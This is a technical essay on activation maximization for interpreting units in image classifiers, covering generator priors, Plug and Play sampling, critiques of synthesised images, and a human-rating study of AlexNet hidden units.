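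The network under study can differ from the encoder, so researchers don't have to train a new generator for each network. However, image quality was best when the two matched. It was worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. The difference in architecture may explain the decline, but greater depth may also weaken the gradient before it reaches the code. A blurry image for a unit in a deeper network is therefore weak evidence about that unit.

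### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM tends to give nearly the same picture from different random starts. For the output unit "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept producing close-ups of one or a few plants against a green background. These resembled the nine photographs that activated the unit most, but ordinary photographs in the class are much more varied. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) tried to fix this in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* by sampling many images instead of searching for the single best one. Each image is drawn in proportion to how probable it is as both a realistic image and a member of the class.

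Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images and p(y | x) the probability that a classifier assigns to class y when given x. The two together define a joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Now fix the class, say y = c for "cardoon". By Bayes' rule, the distribution of cardoon images is

p(x | c) = p(x) · p(c | x) / p(c)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since p(c) does not depend on the image, it drops out of the gradient:

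∂ log p(x | c)/∂x = ∂ log p(c | x)/∂x + ∂ log p(x)/∂x

A standard way to draw samples from a distribution is to climb this gradient while adding random noise at each step, a procedure called Langevin sampling. With a separate step size for each part, the update is

new x = old x + ε₁ · ∂ log p(c | x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂ log p(x)/∂x + noise of standard deviation ε₃

The ε₁ term moves the image towards the chosen class, the ε₂ term moves it towards a realistic image of any kind, and the noise lets the search wander to different examples. (The original paper numbers the first two the other way round.)

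Older methods are special cases of this rule. Setting ε₂ and ε₃ to zero leaves only the class term, which produces a fooling image. A pixel-norm penalty amounts to assuming that p(x) is a bell curve centred on the average image, and DGN-AM relies on a similarly crude assumption about codes.

A better p(x) is hard to write down, but the update needs only the gradient of its logarithm, and a denoising autoencoder can estimate that. This is a network trained to take an input with added noise and return the clean version. If R(x) is its output and σ is the standard deviation of the training noise, then for small σ

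∂ log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

The denoising network's correction points towards more probable inputs. For example, suppose one-dimensional data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the true gradient of log p at x = 2 is −2. With noise of variance 0.01, the best possible denoiser returns 2/1.01 ≈ 1.980, a correction of about −0.0198. Dividing this by 0.01 gives −1.98, close to the true gradient. Diffusion models, which researchers later tried as priors, also generate images by repeated denoising.

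Nguyen and colleagues tried several versions. An autoencoder on pixels modelled images poorly, and the search moved slowly from one image to another. An autoencoder on fc6 codes made the search move faster, but the images were no better or more varied than DGN-AM's. What worked was to use the generator and the encoder together as the autoencoder. The generator draws an image from the code, the encoder computes a new code from the image, and the difference between the new code and the old one serves as the realism term:

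new h = old h + ε₁ · ∂ log p(c | G(h))/∂h + ε₂ · (E(G(h)) − h) + noise

This helps with the weakness of clipping, because a combination of values that no photograph produces is likely to change when the generator turns it into an image and the encoder converts that image back into values.

The best images came from a version with ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = 10⁻⁵ and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. Noise that small is unlikely to explain the variety of the images, and the researchers attribute the improvement over DGN-AM to the learned prior on codes. They also trained this generator without the noise that the denoising formula requires, and left out the step in which exact Langevin sampling rejects some moves. The derivation therefore explains the form of the update but doesn't guarantee that the images appear in their true proportions. For example, ten pictures of one facet of a unit and two of another don't show that the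 first is five times as common.

Producing varied images is especially useful for hidden units. For unit 196 in conv5 of AlexNet, previously described as a face detector, the method produced several types of human face, dog faces, and things that barely resemble a face, such as the windows of a house or what looks like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. A single image of a human face would have suggested that the unit responds to a much narrower range of images.

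Even with a strong image prior, the method produces fooling images in some settings. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions and searched for images matching a given sentence, some results were unrecognisable but got high scores. They suspected that the captioning network was easily fooled and that the gradients for the 10 to 15 words of a caption conflicted.

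### Raw activation or softmax probability?

The derivation changes the quantity to be maximised. DGN-AM maximises the raw activation of an output unit, while the sampling rule calls for the logarithm of a probability. A classifier gets its probabilities from the raw activations by the softmax function:

sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The sum runs over all units in the layer, so the probability of one class depends on the activations of the others.

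The difference matters when two classes look alike. Suppose an image gives the "hartebeest" unit an activation of 10 and the "impala" unit 11, with the other classes negligible. The probability of hartebeest is then about 0.27. If the search adds brown fur and slender legs that raise both activations by 5, the hartebeest unit's raw activation rises to 15, but its probability stays the same. Maximising the raw activation may therefore produce a generic antelope that activates the impala unit as much or more. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* shows images for several pairs of similar classes. Some pairs differ visibly, for example in the impala's longer horns and yellower coat, but the images for Indian and African elephants are almost indistinguishable, as are the photographs that activate those units most.

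The gradient of the log probability removes what the classes share:

∂ log sᵢ/∂x = ∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ · ∂aⱼ/∂x

With only two competing classes, this is the probability of impala, 0.73, times the difference between the two units' gradients. Anything that raises both activations equally contributes nothing, so the search is driven by features that distinguish a hartebeest from an impala.

Earlier researchers had tried maximising the probability itself and got worse images than with raw activations. The gradient of sᵢ is the expression above multiplied by sᵢ, which may explain the worse images. If 1,000 classes start equally likely, sᵢ is 0.001 and its gradient is a thousand times smaller than that of the logarithm, so the search barely starts. Nguyen and colleagues found that maximising the logarithm worked well and recommended it for later studies.

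But a high probability doesn't always mean that the image suits the unit. In the example, the search could leave the hartebeest activation at 10 and lower the impala activation to 5, which would raise the probability of hartebeest from 0.27 to 0.99 without exciting the hartebeest unit any more than before. Nguyen and colleagues tried using probabilities for the two elephants in a preliminary trial, and the patterns became distinct, though the researchers couldn't fully interpret them.

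The choice between raw activation and softmax is less clear for hidden units. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying the softmax across any layer, so that the image excites the chosen unit more than the other units in that layer. Training makes the softmax values in the output layer behave as class probabilities, but the units of conv5 aren't trained to compete in this way, and several of them normally respond to the same photograph. If two units respond to fur, an image that singles out one may have to omit the fur, even though fur is part of what excites it. I think raw activation is the better starting point for finding out what a hidden unit responds to, and softmax is more useful for finding out how it differs from similar units.

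### Searching without gradients, in artificial networks and brains

A generator also makes activation maximization possible where nobody can calculate a gradient, as with a living neuron. The experimenter starts with a set of random codes, shows the animal the image generated from each, and records how strongly the neuron fires. A genetic algorithm keeps the codes whose images produced the strongest firing, recombines and slightly alters them to make a new set, and the cycle repeats. This is feasible because randomly changing a code usually gives another structured picture, rather than the noise that results from randomly changing pixels. Ponce and colleagues (2019) used the DGN-AM generator in this way on neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. According to Nguyen and colleagues' survey, some of the resulting images resembled monkeys and the human nurses whom the animal often met.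 Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, then systematically evaluated the combination of generator and genetic algorithm on units of convolutional networks, where they could run experiments that would be impractical with biological neurons.

More recent work on monkeys uses generated images to test verbal descriptions of what excites a neuron. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 205 neurons in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, and 438 in V1, the first cortical stage. For each neuron, they picked the 15 images out of 1.2 million that should excite it most. A language model captioned these images and condensed the captions into a short description, from which a text-to-image model drew new pictures. The researchers then shifted, rotated and scaled the pictures to suit the neuron. For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the best picture gave a response above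 the 95th percentile for natural images. Random images with the same adjustments reached that level for only 8.8%.

These responses are predictions from a "digital twin", a network trained on recordings to imitate each neuron, and the monkeys never saw the new pictures. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that all the models in the chain learned from data that overlap with ImageNet, so the pictures may suit the digital twin better than they would suit the neuron. The random images did far worse when passed through the same twin, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The descriptions seem to contain something specific to each simulated neuron, but whether the living neurons would respond the same way is untested.

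## Does the image show the unit's preference or the generator's?

A generator trained on photographs may draw a plausible object even for a unit that responds to something quite different. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their 2019 survey. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) still say that a key drawback of using generators as priors is the uncertainty about what comes from the generator.

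The generator's weights are the same in every search, so they don't explain why one unit's image shows a candle and another's shows a lipstick. But they could explain what the images have in common, such as natural colours, sharp textures and a single object in the middle. To find out where those shared properties come from, a researcher can keep the generator fixed and change what the units have learned.

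### Networks trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues ran this test in the 2016 paper that introduced DGN-AM. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The alteration was different for each network. They then used their usual generator to make images for the output units.

| Alteration | Property under test | Images for the altered classes |
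|---|---|---|
| quarters of each photograph shuffled | global structure | cut-up objects |
| colour channels reordered from RGB to BRG | natural colour | objects in the same wrong colours |
| Gaussian blur with a radius of 3 | sharp texture | objects with washed-out detail |

The reordering moves each pixel's blue value into the red channel, its red value into the green channel and its green value into the blue channel. A grass-green pixel with the values (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which is blue.

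The images for the ordinary classes often had coherent structure, realistic colours and sharp detail, while those for the altered classes reproduced the alterations. The generator can therefore produce unnatural images, and the unit's training affects whether it does. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the natural look of their other images does not come only from the prior. In the survey, they suggest using synthesised images to find bugs. If a program accidentally swapped the colour channels of photographs before passing them to a network, the accuracy scores might not reveal it, but the synthesised images would have the wrong colours.

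The test was easier than it may seem, because each network had to tell ordinary photographs from altered ones. A unit for shuffled school buses had to respond more to a shuffled bus than to a whole one, so its activation depended on the property being tested. Units in an ordinary classifier don't have to make such distinctions. If a "candle" unit responds equally to sharp and blurred candles, maximizing its activation favors neither, and any sharpness in the image comes from the generator. The experiment shows that the generator will produce an unnatural property when the activation depends on it, but not that every natural property of an ordinary image reflects something the unit responds to.

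Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the generator was copying photographs from its training set. For each synthesised image, they looked for the most similar training photograph of the same class, comparing pixels and then the activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no evidence of copying.

*Supplementary materials for: Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* describes how images changed as a network learned. Early in training, the image for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean. At around 300,000 training steps, it changed to show the trunks. The generator had stayed the same, so the change must have come from the network.

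The supplement also compares a well-trained network with two trained on only 10% and 25% of ImageNet. These two classified their own training photographs perfectly but got only 20.2% and 31.5% of new ones right, compared with 57.4% for the well-trained network. The images generated for their units looked worse, which again suggests that the network affects the image. But the images were still recognisable, so a network can yield a recognisable image even if it classifies new photographs poorly.

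### Whole buses and close-ups

Some DGN-AM images show an entire object in a typical pose, but for dog breeds the search often produced patches of fur instead of a dog standing on four legs. The generator might have been unable to produce a whole dog, or the unit might have learned from photographs that rarely show one.

To separate these explanations, Nguyen and colleagues took five classes whose images had not shown a typical view: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. From each class, they moved all the photographs with a canonical view, meaning a complete object in its usual pose, into a new class. They enlarged the smaller classes with modified copies until each had about 1,300 photographs, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes.

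The images for the five canonical classes showed canonical views, including an entire bus with wheels and windows and a terrier standing on its feet. The images for the remaining photographs looked much like the earlier ones. The generator and the kind of object were the same within each pair, so the difference must come from what the units learned.

Canonical views were scarce in the original classes, making up 2% of the school-bus photographs, 3% of the tabby cats, 4% of the Irish terriers, 6% of the hartebeests and 18% of the cups. The supplement gives higher shares for five classes whose generated images often showed a canonical view: 19% for joysticks, 29% for lipsticks, 31% for table lamps, 39% for beacons and 49% for bramblings, a kind of finch. But the shares for cups and joysticks are almost the same, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

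The small training set complicates the experiment. If a class has about 1,300 photographs, 2% is only 26, so the unit for canonical buses learned from modified copies of a few dozen pictures at most. A unit trained on so narrow a set may be unusually easy to portray.

The researchers judged both experiments successful because they looked at the pictures and saw the expected property. No participants judged the images without knowing which class each came from, and the paper doesn't report how many images reproduced an alteration. The results are striking enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the experiments don't measure how often the generator adds features that don't reflect the unit's preference.

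Both experiments are also limited because they used output units, for which the researchers had chosen the training photographs. A comparable test for hidden units would need units known from other evidence to respond to a particular texture or fragment. Researchers could then check whether the generator turns the fragment into a whole object.

### Signs of the generator's influence

Some results from the same study suggest that the generator limits what the images can show. For example, image quality was lower for GoogLeNet and ResNet than for CaffeNet, the network the generator was trained to invert. GoogLeNet and ResNet have different architectures from CaffeNet, but all three networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the training data can't explain the difference in quality.

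Poor classification also cannot explain why ResNet gave worse images than GoogLeNet, because ResNet was the more accurate network. Its five best guesses included the right label for 93.3% of images (its "top-5" accuracy), compared with 88.9% for GoogLeNet. Among networks with CaffeNet's architecture, however, the more accurate ones gave better images.

Changing the training data while keeping the architecture did much less harm. Although the generator was trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, it worked well on the AlexNet trained on scenes. The images were less sharp and clear for a heavily modified CaffeNet trained on videos of human activities, but both the architecture and the data had changed in that case. Together, these cases suggest that architecture matters more than training data, though depth may also have played a part.

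This makes it risky to compare networks by their images. Nguyen and colleagues warn in the survey that a prior may favour one network or dataset over another. If one network's images look clearer, its units may respond to more recognisable things, or the network may resemble the one that the generator learned to invert. The second possibility is a particular concern with CaffeNet and AlexNet, for which the match is closest.

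A more specific weakness is that the generator draws animal faces poorly. The supplement identifies four hidden units affected by this, in the fourth, fifth and sixth layers. The older method with hand-designed priors had indicated what these units responded to, but a viewer who saw only the generator's images might have wrongly concluded that they responded to nothing recognisable.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the settings that gave the best-looking images, which is reasonable if the aim is to help people interpret units. But choosing this way could make a unit's preference look clearer than it is. For the same unit, one setting can produce a clear object and another a strange texture, and a researcher who chooses by appearance will keep the object even if the texture excites the unit more.

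Activation and recognisability were not correlated, which adds to this concern. However, the researchers reported no figures for this, and activations are hard to compare across units because each unit has its own scale. If the finding holds, a recognisable image may not be close to the unit's maximum, and the search may have succeeded even when the image is unrecognisable.

### Units with more than one preference

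Even with a perfect generator, one image could not show everything that some units respond to. A multifaceted unit responds to visibly different versions of one concept, such as the faces of humans and lions. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. For example, one GoogLeNet unit responds to cats, foxes and cars.

Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 for human faces and 9 for lion faces. A search that finds the true maximum returns a human face, and nothing in the picture shows that a lion face would activate the unit almost as strongly. Restarting from another random image often gives a similar result, and Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey that remedies such as adding a reward for differing from an earlier image have had limited success. If researchers require two images to differ, they must also decide by how much and by what measure, and a strong enough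 requirement would produce different images even for a unit that responds to only one kind of image.

An experiment in the supplement indicates what may happen with polysemantic units, although its purpose was to make art. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that excite two output units at once by maximising the sum of their activations:

h* = argmax [a₁(G(h)) + a₂(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

When the search maximized the summed activation of two units, one unit often dominated. If a bell pepper was easier to produce than a candle, the image showed only a bell pepper. A single polysemantic hidden unit that added up its responses to two concepts would give the same objective, so if one concept dominated, the image would hide the unit's preference for the other.

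They then added a penalty, γ|a₁ − a₂|, to keep the two activations similar. Some of the new images showed both objects, such as a brambling sitting on a dining table. Others merged the two, so "goldfish" and "brambling" gave a red brambling, and "gazelle" and "brambling" gave a bird with horns. Anyone who saw the red brambling without knowing its origin would probably think it came from a unit that detects red birds, although neither unit had been trained to detect them.

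Hidden units have no such balancing penalty and may not add up their responses in this way, so we can't infer from the experiment how often such mergers occur. The experiment does show that a generator can combine two unrelated preferences into one believable object. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) quotes an earlier article by other researchers, which states that neural networks often contain polysemantic neurons.

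### Does a network process these images like photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the images. They argue that if an image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. An image that activates the "cat" output through mostly different units would reveal little about how the network handles real cats.

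They tested InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet's architecture, and images made by the method of *Feature Visualization*, which uses hand-designed constraints and no generator. They randomly picked ten output units and made ten images for each. For every layer, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far two images rank the layer's activations in the same order. They compared

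- photographs of the same class with each other
- photographs of different classes
- the synthesised images for a class with photographs of that class.

Write r with a label for the average correlation in each comparison. The score for a layer is then

s = (r_synthesised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

A score of 1 means the synthesised images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of a different class do. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes, and 0.35 between synthesised images and photographs of their class, the score is (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

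The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. There, the activations for an image generated for "cat" were about as similar to those for real cats as the activations for a flower or a pizza were. The score rose in the last third. Some rise is to be expected, because the search had made the output unit respond strongly and the last layers feed it almost directly. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

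Low scores in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, because those layers respond to colours and edges, and synthesised images have unusual colours and edges. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but they do see a problem in the low scores in the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these images do not explain how networks process natural images.

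A reviewer suggested that any unfamiliar picture might score badly, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with NINCO, a collection of photographs from classes not in ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, NINCO photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than synthesised images were to photographs of their class. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, although the synthesised images may be further from the training data than any NINCO photograph.

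It is uncertain how far this result applies to images from a generator. Their colours and textures are closer to those of photographs, so they might well score higher. But a higher score would not settle whether the content comes from the unit. Geirhos and colleagues give an example in which every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. A generator that has learned to put cows on grass could produce this picture. The test can therefore expose an unnatural image, but it can't detect natural-looking content that the generator added. The researchers also tested only output units, which they chose because they know which class each should respond to.

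### What the maximum leaves undetermined

Geirhos and colleagues then asked what anyone could learn from a perfect search. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for an image x, with all pixel values and activations between 0 and 1. They assume the user receives the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations. The user may then apply any rule to predict f(x) for a new image.

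Guessing the midpoint between a unit's highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for a general neural network no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images and the same two activations for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

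An example with two-pixel images shows why. Suppose 0 is black and 1 is white, and one unit has the activation f = x₁ while another has g = 1 − x₂. Both units reach their maximum of 1 on the image (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 on (0, 1), so the user receives identical information about them. But on an all-white image, (1, 1), the first unit's activation is 1 and the second's is 0. Any single prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

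The result depends on what the user already knows about f:

| Known about f | Can the extremes predict f(x)? | Can they tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, or only that it is a neural network | no | no |
| it always rises, or always falls, as pixel values increase | no | no |
| it is convex (it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points) | no | no |
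| a limit on how fast it can change | no | only if the limit is small |
| it is linear in two or more inputs | no | no |
| it is linear in one input | yes | yes |
| it is constant | yes | yes |

"No" means that predictions are not guaranteed to succeed, though some do. For example, with linear functions of two pixels, some positions of the extremes reveal the whole function.

The proofs also assume that the user knows nothing about photographs, other units or the training data, and a prediction counts as bad if it fails on a single image, even one that looks like static. Someone who studies a real unit has more information and usually cares only about natural images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis. Their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but how often training produces such misleading units is an open problem. The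 theory is therefore compatible with experiments in which people use the images to predict activations better than chance, though it rules out a general guarantee that they can.

The same argument applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, since two units can share their top few photographs and respond differently to the rest. The argument is therefore no reason to prefer photographs to synthesised images.

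The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using earlier data on how well people understood each unit's images. They started from photographs that excited each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps of the search. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36. A second measure, the distance of the whole search path from a straight line, showed no relation (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

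People with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its responses to photographs stay almost the same.

### Staying close to real images

Some later methods try to keep synthesised images natural without a generator. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and solves

x* = argmax [a(x) − λ‖b(x) − b(x₀)‖]

where b(x) is the list of activations in an earlier layer. The penalty keeps the network's internal response to the new image close to its response to the photograph, while the first term exaggerates whatever excites the unit. When the researchers repeated the test from *Don't trust your eyes*, conventional visualisations again did badly. With a suitable λ, the accentuated images did very well, and on average they resembled photographs of the class more than those photographs resembled each other.

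This answers the criticism that synthesised images must produce unnatural intermediate activations. It is weaker evidence that the images explain the unit. The method starts from a real photograph and rewards intermediate activations close to that photograph's, so its images are likely to pass a test that measures whether activations are similar.

An advantage of this method over a generator is that the starting photograph is known, so a viewer can compare the two pictures and see exactly what the search changed. But those changes can mislead. In *Feature Accentuation*, the researchers increased the "school bus" output for a photograph of an iguana, and the image changed considerably even though the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. They therefore add a map of the regions that contributed to the activation and hide changes elsewhere. They also caution that a realistic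 image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that exposing an irrelevant feature may require moving further from the photograph than their penalty allows.

VITAL matches an image to real photographs instead of maximising a unit's activation. For a hidden unit, Görgün and colleagues collect the patches of training photographs that activate it most. They then adjust an image until the activations in several earlier layers have roughly the same distribution as they do for those patches. To match the distributions, they sort the activations in each channel from lowest to highest and reduce the differences between the sorted lists. A picture with ten ears would produce more high values in an "ear" channel than the real patches do, so the method discourages repetition.

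This method has no generator that could add objects to the image, but the patches can still introduce them. If most of the patches that excite a beak detector also contain grass, matching their activations will tend to put grass in the image. To address this, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response. The image then depends on how accurately those estimates separate the beak from the grass.

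## How often do people recognise an object in a hidden unit's images?

The researchers who developed these methods mostly judged the images themselves, usually knowing which unit each image came from. A published figure also has room for only a few units. If the image for one conv5 filter looks like a lighthouse, that is little evidence about the other 255 filters. For *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues instead showed images for thousands of AlexNet units to 333 paid volunteers and asked whether they could see an object. They describe the experiment as the first quantitative assessment of activation maximization images.

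The team, mostly psychologists, wanted to know whether any hidden unit stands for one kind of object. Some earlier work on other networks had reported "grandmother cells", units that respond more strongly to every member of one category than to anything else. Researchers had sometimes treated a recognisable AM image as evidence for such units. The team also included Anh Nguyen, who had helped develop the method and was first author of the paper on Plug and Play Generative Networks.

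### Panels and lists

Gale and colleagues generated the images with the public Plug and Play code at its default settings, running each search for 200 steps. They made 100 images for each unit and arranged them in a 10 by 10 grid, so a rater judged each unit by the whole grid instead of a single image.

Every unit got the same settings, so nobody could choose the most recognisable image for particular units. But activations have different scales in different layers, so the same settings may balance activation and realism differently from layer to layer. The paper also doesn't report the activations that the finished images produced, so readers can't check how well each search succeeded.

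The panels came from three layers that the researchers expected to differ. Other studies had found conv5 filters that respond to things such as dog faces, whereas fc6 units often seemed to combine several concepts. The 3,299 panels covered all 256 conv5 filters, a random half of the fc6 units (2,048) and 995 of the 1,000 output units. The researchers left out the other five output units by mistake. Nobody rated images for fc7, the last hidden layer.

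There were too many panels for one volunteer to judge, so the researchers divided them into 64 lists of 51 or 52. Each list had 4 panels from conv5, 32 from fc6 and 15 or 16 from fc8. Fifty-one of the lists had five raters each, and the other 13 had six, for a total of 333 participants.

### The raters' task

Gale, Blything and colleagues recruited the volunteers through the website Prolific and ran the task online, according to their earlier conference paper on the same experiment, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (2019). They told the volunteers to look for common objects (such as a car or a banjo), animals (such as a fish or a bird) and places (such as a theatre or a volcano).

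Participants said whether the images in each panel had an object, animal or place in common. If they answered "yes", they named it in simple terms, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish". They first did six practice trials, with panels of 20 images that varied in how easy they were to interpret. During training they also saw panels whose images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, and learned that the right answer for these was "no".

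The researchers analysed the names only for units that enough raters had answered "yes" to. They read the names and compared them with each other and with ImageNet's class labels, counting a match if they referred to roughly the same kind of thing. In one case, they treated "beer", "glass" and "drink" as agreeing with each other and with the classes "wine glass" and "beer". They said most responses needed far less interpretation. Blything (2020), in *Human interpretation of activation maximization images*, published the task under an open licence, so other researchers can run it on new images.

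### What the raters saw

The table combines the percentages from the journal paper with the numbers of judgements from the conference paper. The last three rows cover only units that reached the 80% threshold.

| | conv5 | fc6 | fc8 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 256 | 2,048 | 995 |
| Judgements | 1,332 | 10,656 | 5,181 |
| "Yes" responses | 21.7% ± 1.1 | 21.0% ± 0.4 | 71.2% ± 0.6 |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" | 4.3% ± 1.3 | 3.1% ± 0.4 | 59.3% ± 1.6 |
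| Overlap among the raters' names | 89.5% ± 5.7 | 80.4% ± 4.1 | 96.5% ± 0.4 |
| Overlap with the class of the most activating photograph | 34.1% ± 14.4 | 23.3% ± 5.9 | 95.4% ± 0.6 |
| Overlap with the class that has the highest average activation | 0% | 18.9% ± 5.9 | 94.6% ± 0.7 |

The percentages in the fourth row correspond to about 11 filters in conv5, 63 of the tested units in fc6 and 590 output units. If the untested half of fc6 is similar, the whole layer would have about 126 such units out of 4,096.

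All the raters saw an object in the images for conv5 filter 183, fc6 unit 319 and the "eggnog" output unit. They called the object in filter 183's images "dogs", and the photograph that activated this filter most showed a flat-coated retriever. They called the object in unit 319's images either "green peppers" or "apples", and the photograph that activated this unit most showed Granny Smith apples. Their names for the object in the "eggnog" images included "beverage" and "drink". No rater saw an object in the images for conv5 filter 65 or fc6 unit 103.

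At least by this measure, conv5 filters are no more recognisable than the supposedly mixed units of fc6, although earlier studies might have suggested they would be. The shares of "yes" responses are less than one percentage point apart, and the difference between 4.3% and 3.1% is smaller than its margin of error.

The errors on the "yes" responses match the usual formula for a standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction of "yes" responses and n is the number of judgements. For conv5 this gives √(0.217 × 0.783/1,332) ≈ 0.011. The formula assumes that all 1,332 judgements are independent, but each panel received five or six of them and each person made four, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. This hardly affects the comparison between hidden and output units, which differ by 50 percentage points.

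### Is the agreement more than chance?

With only five raters, a few units could reach 80% by luck. Suppose the panels did not differ at all, so that each rater said "yes" to any conv5 panel with probability p = 0.217, independently of the others. The probability that at least four of the five raters say "yes" is then

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.0087 + 0.0005 = 0.0092

or about 0.9%. For a panel with six raters, five of the six have to say "yes" to reach 80%, and the probability falls to about 0.24%. The same calculation for each layer, allowing for how many panels had five or six raters, gives these numbers:

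| Layer | Units expected to reach 80% by luck | Units that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | about 2 | about 11 |
| fc6 | about 14 | about 63 |
| fc8 | about 528 | about 590 |

In both hidden layers, four to six times as many units reached the threshold as would by chance. The raters must have been responding to something in the panels, so the 4.3% reflects real agreement.

For output units the excess is proportionally much smaller, mainly because the test is less sensitive there. When 71% of all responses are "yes", more than half of the panels would reach the threshold even if raters answered at random at that rate. The names raters gave are better evidence for these units, since people who see nothing in particular have no reason to write the same word.

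Some people may say "yes" more readily than others. This would not change the expected numbers if the researchers assigned people to lists without regard to this habit, because lenient raters on some lists would be balanced by strict raters on others. But it could concentrate the passing units on a few lists. If four very lenient people shared a list, up to 32 fc6 units could reach the threshold at once, which is half the number observed. Counting the passing units on each list would reveal any such cluster. The 80.4% overlap among names in fc6 makes this explanation unlikely, because people who say "yes" out of habit would probably name different things.

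Two people might write the same name for a unit without seeing the same thing, because "dog" and "bird" are likely guesses for a vague furry or feathery picture. Gale and colleagues don't report how much overlap in names to expect by chance. One could estimate it by comparing each rater's name for a unit with the names that other people gave to different units.

### The effect of the threshold

The "fewer than 5%" figure covers only the units on which nearly all raters agreed. Most of the "yes" responses in the hidden layers went to other units. In conv5, about 289 of the 1,332 judgements (21.7%) were "yes". The 11 filters that reached the threshold can account for at most 66 of these, even if each had six raters who all said "yes", so more than three quarters of the "yes" responses went to filters whose raters disagreed. In fc6, the share is over four fifths.

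A panel that three of five people call "dogs" falls into this disputed group, and the analysis counts it the same as a panel in which nobody saw anything. Yet three people independently writing the same name is fairly good evidence that the panel contains something dog-like. The paper reports only the share of units above the threshold, so readers can't tell how many hidden units had three matching names and how many had a single "yes".

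Five raters are also too few to judge any one unit precisely. If 80% of all people would see an object in a panel, the formula above gives only a 74% chance that at least four of five raters will say "yes". If 60% would, the panel still passes 34% of the time. A new group of volunteers would therefore probably confirm some of the 11 filters, drop others and add a few, so the total is more reliable than the list of filters.

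The wording of the threshold is also inconsistent. In their methods, the researchers refer to units for which "over 80%" of people agreed that there was an object, but their table heading is "≥ 80%". With six raters, both versions require at least five "yes" responses (83%). With five raters, as for about four fifths of the hidden units, "at least 80%" requires only four, while "over 80%" requires all five.

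The reported numbers suggest that four "yes" answers from five raters were enough. For the 11 conv5 filters, the average overlap with the class of the most activating photograph is 34.1%, which adds up to 3.75 across the filters. If the overlap for each filter is the fraction of its names that match, filters with five or six names contribute only fifths or sixths, which cannot add up to 3.75. At least one filter must then have had four names, presumably because four of its five raters said "yes". The error of 14.4 points also fits this reading if all the names matched for three filters and three of four matched for another.

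A unanimity threshold would make the result more striking, because five independent raters would all say "yes" to a conv5 panel only about 0.05% of the time. Either way, the 4.3% is based only on "yes" responses, so it includes filters whose raters all saw an object but disagreed about what it was. Also requiring the names to match would give a lower figure.

### What does a "no" mean?

The experiment measured how often people see a whole object, animal or place in the images, not how often the images make sense to them. If all 100 images for a filter showed the same red and white stripes, careful raters should have answered "no", even though they could have described what the filter seemed to respond to. This rule is sensible for a study of object detectors, because a unit that responds to stripes isn't one. But the result doesn't show that 95% of hidden units produce meaningless images.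 Many of the "no" responses may have been to clear textures, shapes or colours, and the published figures don't separate these from panels that looked like nothing at all.

Parts of objects are harder to classify than whole objects. The instructions gave only whole objects as examples, so a rater who saw 100 patches of fur had to decide whether they showed an animal or a texture. Conv5 filters often respond to such fragments. Some of the disagreement among raters may therefore have been about how to interpret the question rather than what the images showed.

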